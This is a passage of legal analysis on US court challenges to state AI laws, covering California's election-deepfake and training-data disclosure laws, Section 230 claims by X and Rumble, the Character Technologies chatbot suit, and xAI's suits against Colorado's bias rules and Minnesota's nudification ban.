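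The experts disagreed about whether correcting a deepfake is enough. Alvarez stated that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The challengers' expert pointed to two tools on X that he said already worked at scale: Community Notes, through which users add corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok. Mendez held that California had provided "no substantial evidence" that such alternatives would fail. Disagreements between experts often require a trial, and Mendez settled this one rather quickly. He reasoned that the state had the burden of proof and had not shown that it explored the alternatives before restricting speech.

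California also argued that the law did not apply to the challengers, because parody would not be mistaken for an authentic record. But in 2024 the state had told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and at the August 2025 hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken some of the challengers' videos for real, so the law applied to those videos unless they carried the label, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He refused to apply the less demanding test that courts use for campaign-finance disclosures, because the label compelled speech that was not commercial.

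California suggested that the court strike out only the rule on text size, but that would not have saved the label requirement, because the remaining provision would have required a label on satire and none on a deepfake meant to deceive. Mendez also struck down the audio rule, which he had spared in 2024, because it applied only to candidates who portray themselves. His reasoning leaves some room for a law that requires a modest label on all deceptive election media. But such a law would still compel political speech, and California would have to defend it under strict scrutiny.

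Mendez separately held that AB 2839 was too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment. Whether a video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who sees it. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and alienate other voters, and the person posting it cannot know which effect will matter more.

Although Judge Mendez found AB 2839 invalid on its face, his order bars state officials from enforcing it against the three challengers but no one else. The 2024 injunction had no such limit. He did not explain the change, but two months earlier the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people outside the case. AB 2839 therefore remains in effect for everyone else. If a private recipient of a deepfake sued another Californian under the law, the defendant could cite Mendez's reasoning,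 but a state judge would not have to follow it.

### Whose speech the court protected

In the ruling, Mendez treated the videos as the work of the people who made and posted them, and he protected their right to mock politicians. He compared AI-made video to video games and social media, which were also new when courts first extended the First Amendment to them. On that view, AI is a medium people use to speak. The ruling did not decide whether a machine's output is itself speech.

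Mendez did not have to consider a video that an AI agent made and posted without anyone choosing its message, or a law that bars developers from offering a voice-cloning tool. No AI developer took part in the case, and the state was trying to regulate what people distributed, without restricting any model. Kohls had chosen his target and published the result, so he would have a good claim even under the Knight essay's test, which depends on how much a person contributed to an output.

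### AB 2655 and Section 230

X Corp. challenged AB 2655 on November 14, 2024, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* docket in Pollard (2025). Rumble, a video platform, sued later that month. The court combined their cases with Kohls's, and California agreed to hold off on enforcing the law.

The platforms argued that AB 2655 violated the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. On August 5, 2025, Judge Mendez ruled for them under Section 230 alone. Courts generally avoid a constitutional question if they can decide a case on a statute.

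Section 230 forbids treating a provider of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble were such providers or that their users supplied the deepfakes, so the case depended on whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. According to X Corp.'s account of the ruling, which Mendez read aloud in court, he held that it did. He reasoned that removing content is something publishers do, that adding a label resembles editing, and that the reporting system existed to support the other two duties. He also found that the reporting duty violated a second part of Section 230, which protects services that give people technical tools for restricting objectionable material.

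The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects X Corp. and Rumble. Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert settled their own claims against AB 2655 in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). California promised not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 protects. Judge Mendez did not decide the First Amendment claims.

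The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 (No. 25-6138). Its main argument is that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because publishers choose what to publish and the law gives platforms no choice about covered content. X Corp. responds that making a publisher liable for publishing is exactly how a law takes away its choice. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), FIRE and TechFreedom accuse California of "chutzpah" because its argument would let it escape Section 230 by abolishing the editorial discretion that the statute protects.

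Platforms would also still have had to decide which posts the law covered. X carries about 170 billion posts a year, and Mendez found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections. X Corp. gives the example of a 2023 Republican ad that used AI to depict imagined disasters in a second Biden term. The ad's description said AI had made it, and the ad may not have falsely shown Biden doing anything. Yet legislators cited it as an example of election misinformation, so a platform could not safely assume the law permitted it.

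California's other arguments are no stronger. AB 2655 required platforms to find and remove copies of anything they had already taken down, which contradicts the state's contention that the law does not make them monitor their users. California also argues that the platforms' only duty is to obey the law, but that reasoning would exempt every state statute from Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit has already applied Section 230 to claims under state statutes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had warned that the bill would probably face a Section 230 challenge.

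The Ninth Circuit could still rule on the First Amendment question, because an appeals court may uphold a ruling for a different reason than the trial judge gave. Some of the challengers have asked it to do so. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that AB 2655 restricts even true speech and that California has no evidence of an existing problem. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Mendez's finding, based on the state's evidence about AB 2839, that deepfakes endanger elections. But if the judges agree with Mendez about Section 230, they don't need to consider either argument.

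Cahill (2026), X Corp.'s law firm, reported in March that outside groups had filed eleven amicus briefs supporting the challengers. No decision had emerged by early December 2026. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, and California does not appear to have appealed the judgment against AB 2839. If it did not, the Ninth Circuit will not review Mendez's First Amendment analysis in this appeal.

A victory under Section 230 would help platforms more than AI developers. The statute covers only information that someone else provides, and a court might decide that a developer is at least partly responsible for what its own model produces.

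### Minnesota and Montana

According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Kohls and Mary Franson, a state representative, challenged a similar law in Minnesota ten days after he sued California. Minnesota's law made it a crime to spread a deepfake in the period before an election, without the consent of the person shown, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Courts are usually more protective of speech when a law carries criminal penalties, but the challengers did worse in Minnesota than in California.

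To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which here means facing a credible threat that the state will enforce the law against them. In January 2025 the trial judge found that Kohls lacked standing because he labels his videos as parody and the law covered only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe. Franson had waited about sixteen months after the law passed before seeking a preliminary injunction, which undermined her claim of urgency. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, also ruled on standing and delay, and did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

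Minnesota's law fared differently from California's partly because the two states defended themselves differently. California did not dispute Kohls's standing and told the court that voters might believe his video, which made it hard to argue later that the law exempted him. A state that disclaims any power over labeled parody from the start has a better chance of keeping its law in force, at least until someone whose parody is less obvious sues. X Corp. challenged Minnesota's law in April 2025 under the First Amendment and Section 230. The argument that defeated Kohls would be harder to use against a platform, because platforms carry unlabeled deepfakes as well as labeled ones.

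Montana's law, unlike Minnesota's, was enjoined in September 2026. Montana, like California, is in the Ninth Circuit, so a federal appeal over its law could require the Ninth Circuit to decide the First Amendment question that it may be able to avoid in the AB 2655 case.

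## AI developers' own free-speech claims

Judge Mendez did not have to decide whether an AI developer has speech rights in its model's output. Character Technologies had raised that question a few months before his 2025 rulings, as a defense in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, has since sued California, Colorado and Minnesota, claiming that their AI laws violate the First Amendment.

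### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs an app on which people talk with AI characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and she sued the company, its founders and Google. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment bars claims like Garcia's against chatbots, just as it has barred similar claims against other media.

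On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the suit go ahead. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by" a language model are speech, and suggested that the technology might differ from books, films and video games. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that Conway was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". A judge rules on a motion to dismiss before the sides have gathered evidence, and assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. So Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the First Amendment defense again later.

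Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. This fits poorly with the rest of the order, because that right has little effect until a court decides that there is speech to receive. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the result. The criticism has some merit, because she allowed claims that could make the company liable for its chatbot's words without deciding whether those words were speech. But the company was responsible for arguing that they were, and she thought it had not done so.

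A defendant usually cannot appeal right away when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order, and it does not bind other judges.

In July 2026, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* reported that Google had failed to end a suit over false statements by its AI. A court can let a defamation case proceed without deciding whether AI outputs are speech, because the First Amendment allows some liability for false statements even when a person makes them. A suit against OpenAI raises that question more directly. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a widow's claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. She disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

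### Training data and the tests for compelled disclosure

xAI's California suit is about words that the company itself would have to write, so it does not depend on whether outputs are speech. AB 2013 requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026, claiming that this was compelled speech.

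A requirement to publish specific content normally faces strict scrutiny because it dictates what the speaker says. Courts are more lenient about regulation of commercial speech, a category that includes advertising but has disputed boundaries. In *Central Hudson* (1980), which concerned an electric utility's advertising, the Supreme Court adopted a form of intermediate scrutiny under which a restriction on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

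The Court was even more lenient in *Zauderer* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

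Most disclosure laws survive if *Zauderer* applies, but courts have narrowed it, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is controversial. The next year, the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about cell-phone radiation, but courts have since rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk.

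The Ninth Circuit has also narrowed what counts as commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. However, it suggested a state could require them to disclose their existing policies. The court blocked another requirement, that online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because companies would have to give opinions about what is harmful.

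Some judges and companies want to limit *Zauderer* to its original purpose, correcting misleading advertisements. This is still a minority view, but it influenced the AB 2013 ruling.

### Why xAI lost in March 2026

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in Los Angeles refused to block AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He held that the law probably regulates commercial speech because a training-data summary helps people choose between AI models, even though it doesn't propose a sale. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

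xAI argued that California was really trying to root out bias in training data and so influence what Grok says. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute asked developers to report bias or change their outputs. A summary might still lead some customers to avoid a model whose data they consider politically slanted. He thought customers were entitled to make that choice.

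He then chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*, although by his account xAI itself had argued for *Zauderer* at this step. He was inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but observed that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he thought later evidence might show that they have little value for important decisions or that California demanded more than it needed. He therefore saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but refused an injunction because that requires a likelihood of winning. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had brought an as-applied challenge, so it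 needed facts about its own datasets and how disclosure would harm it. It could supply those facts later without revealing the trade secrets it wants to protect, for instance by filing under seal.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes the brief it filed on July 22 in support of a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. The court could uphold Bernal's ruling and leave xAI free to win later with better evidence. If it decided instead that training-data summaries are not commercial speech, the law would face strict scrutiny, and so might other AI disclosure laws in the region.

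### Safety disclosures under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The most likely speech objection to both laws is that they compel developers to speak, since neither includes SB 1047's ban on release.

Bernal's reasoning would help these laws less than it helped AB 2013. He called the training-data summaries commercial speech because customers could use them to compare products. A business choosing a model may want to know how its developer tests for dangerous behavior, but few of the people most at risk from a biological weapon are customers. The state would have to argue either that the disclosures still inform buyers or that commercial speech includes information about a product's danger to people who aren't customers.

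The content of the disclosures matters too. A requirement to publish a safety policy that a company already follows resembles a requirement to disclose existing moderation policies, which the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could impose. A requirement to assess catastrophic risk is closer to the requirement to report on risks to children, which the same court blocked. Experts disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are, so a developer could also cite the acrylamide and glyphosate cases to argue that the subject is controversial.

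California can reasonably answer that a developer writing a safety framework states its own conclusions, including that the risk is low, whereas a warning label makes a company repeat the government's conclusion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and not to impose the government's framing of a contested issue. On that advice, the provisions easiest to defend are those that require a developer to report what tests it ran and what it found, and the hardest would be any that require it to discuss a danger it does not think exists.

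A Ninth Circuit ruling on AB 2013 would not bind a New York court considering the RAISE Act.

### Colorado's bias rules

xAI objected to Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. xAI claimed that the bias rules would compel Grok to express the state's views.

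This claim was more ambitious than the one against AB 2013. Bernal could answer xAI that California had asked only for information, but Colorado's duty of care might have required a developer to change its model. If a state ordered a chatbot to give approved answers about race, a court would have good reason to treat the order as viewpoint discrimination. But a lender that rejects applicants because of their race is not protected merely because software wrote the rejection, and most of the decisions SB 24-205 covered were of that kind. xAI's argument was therefore stronger for conversations with Grok than for the hiring and lending systems at the center of the law.

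The Justice Department joined the case with a separate equal protection claim. It argued that the law pushed companies to take race and sex into account while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether anything Grok produces is speech.

Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced the law before it took effect and before any court had ruled on xAI's speech claim.

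### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* concerns AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video, or doing it for them. Nudifying means depicting an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that person. The law exempts software that takes substantial technical or artistic skill to use. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

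Only one legislator voted against Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, in 11 days after xAI launched an image-editing feature.

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It did not defend the abusive images, and says that it forbids users to make them. It argued instead that the law is overbroad, meaning that it covers so much protected speech that a court should strike it down even though some applications are valid. The law has no exception for consent, or for art, medicine or journalism. Its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, so it could cover images that few people would call nude. xAI also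 gave the example of a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because xAI itself calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" for images "that users create". The state also argued that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because it suspends and even sues users who make nudified images. This second argument works for abusive users but is weaker for satirists. If the law forbids images that xAI would otherwise allow, the company and the people who want to make them have the same interest.

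The state cited the cases about code, including Corley's, to support its claim that the law regulates a tool. It also cited the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files and said the court had held that such code is not expressive. That overstates the ruling, because the panel never decided whether the files were speech. Corley's case supports the state better, because he lost even though his program was partly speech.

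The state's claim that the law is content-neutral is harder to defend. Nobody can tell whether Grok has broken the law without looking at what an image depicts. The state relied on *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule can be content-neutral even if officials must read a sign to apply it. But Austin's rule depended on whether a sign advertised something located elsewhere, whereas Minnesota's depends on which body part an image shows.

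The state had a stronger argument about the burden of a facial challenge. Many of the images the law targets, such as sexual images of real children, have no First Amendment protection. xAI said that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national center for missing and exploited children. It gave no comparable figures for lawful images that the ban would block, and a few examples of satire may not be enough to meet the burden under *Moody*.

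The state also argued that the law exempts parody, because a parody does not look real. A similar argument had helped Minnesota defeat Kohls's challenge to its election-deepfake law. It is weaker here, because the nudification ban depends on whether the body part looks real, not on whether viewers would believe the scene. A picture of a politician boxing shirtless could be an obvious joke and still show a realistic chest. The state added that a satirist could still use Photoshop, and that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. These other ways to speak matter under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny the state would also have to explain why it could not exempt consenting adults.

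### Rulings on delay, and the question of knowledge

The trial judge, Donovan Frank, twice refused to block the law without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. In a two-page *Order* on July 31, Frank (2026) denied emergency relief because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. The state pointed out that challengers to a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, due to start the same day, had all sued by early June.

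On September 4, Frank denied a preliminary injunction. He found that the delay suggested xAI did not face irreparable harm, and that the public interest favored the state. He left the First Amendment question open (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026) and called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). By then xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota, according to Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

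The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts deciding such requests normally consider both who is likely to win and the harm from waiting, so the judges probably disagreed with Frank about harm and may have seen merit in the speech claim. xAI's delay was much shorter than the 16 months that hurt one challenger to Minnesota's election-deepfake law in the same court, which might explain the different result.

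Jeff Kosseff, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees strict liability, which requires no proof of knowledge or fault, as the main problem with Minnesota's AI nudification ban. He told MPR News that a company could owe $500,000 even if it did not know about an image and had tried to prevent it (*First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He still thought Minnesota had a better case than California did with its election law, because intimate images are easier to regulate than political speech. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (November 2026), Kosseff suggested that the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before an AI company is liable.

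The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for booksellers to stock obscene books, even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court struck down the ordinance because a careful bookseller would have sold only books he had inspected, and the public would have lost access to many lawful ones. xAI can make the same argument about image editing. With $500,000 at stake for each mistake, it has reason to block far more than the law forbids, or to withdraw the feature from Minnesota.

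The comparison is imperfect because a bookseller does not write the books, while Grok generates every image and xAI can check each one automatically before the user sees it. The state says xAI admits it can disable nudification selectively. But filters make mistakes, and users look for ways around them.

A court might avoid the problem by reading the law more narrowly. The statute forbids a company to "allow" nudification, and a judge could hold that a company does not allow what it does not know about and has tried to stop. The state did not propose that reading in its August brief, arguing instead that xAI plainly knows how people misuse Grok. That may be true, but the argument would not protect a smaller company that does not know how people misuse its product.
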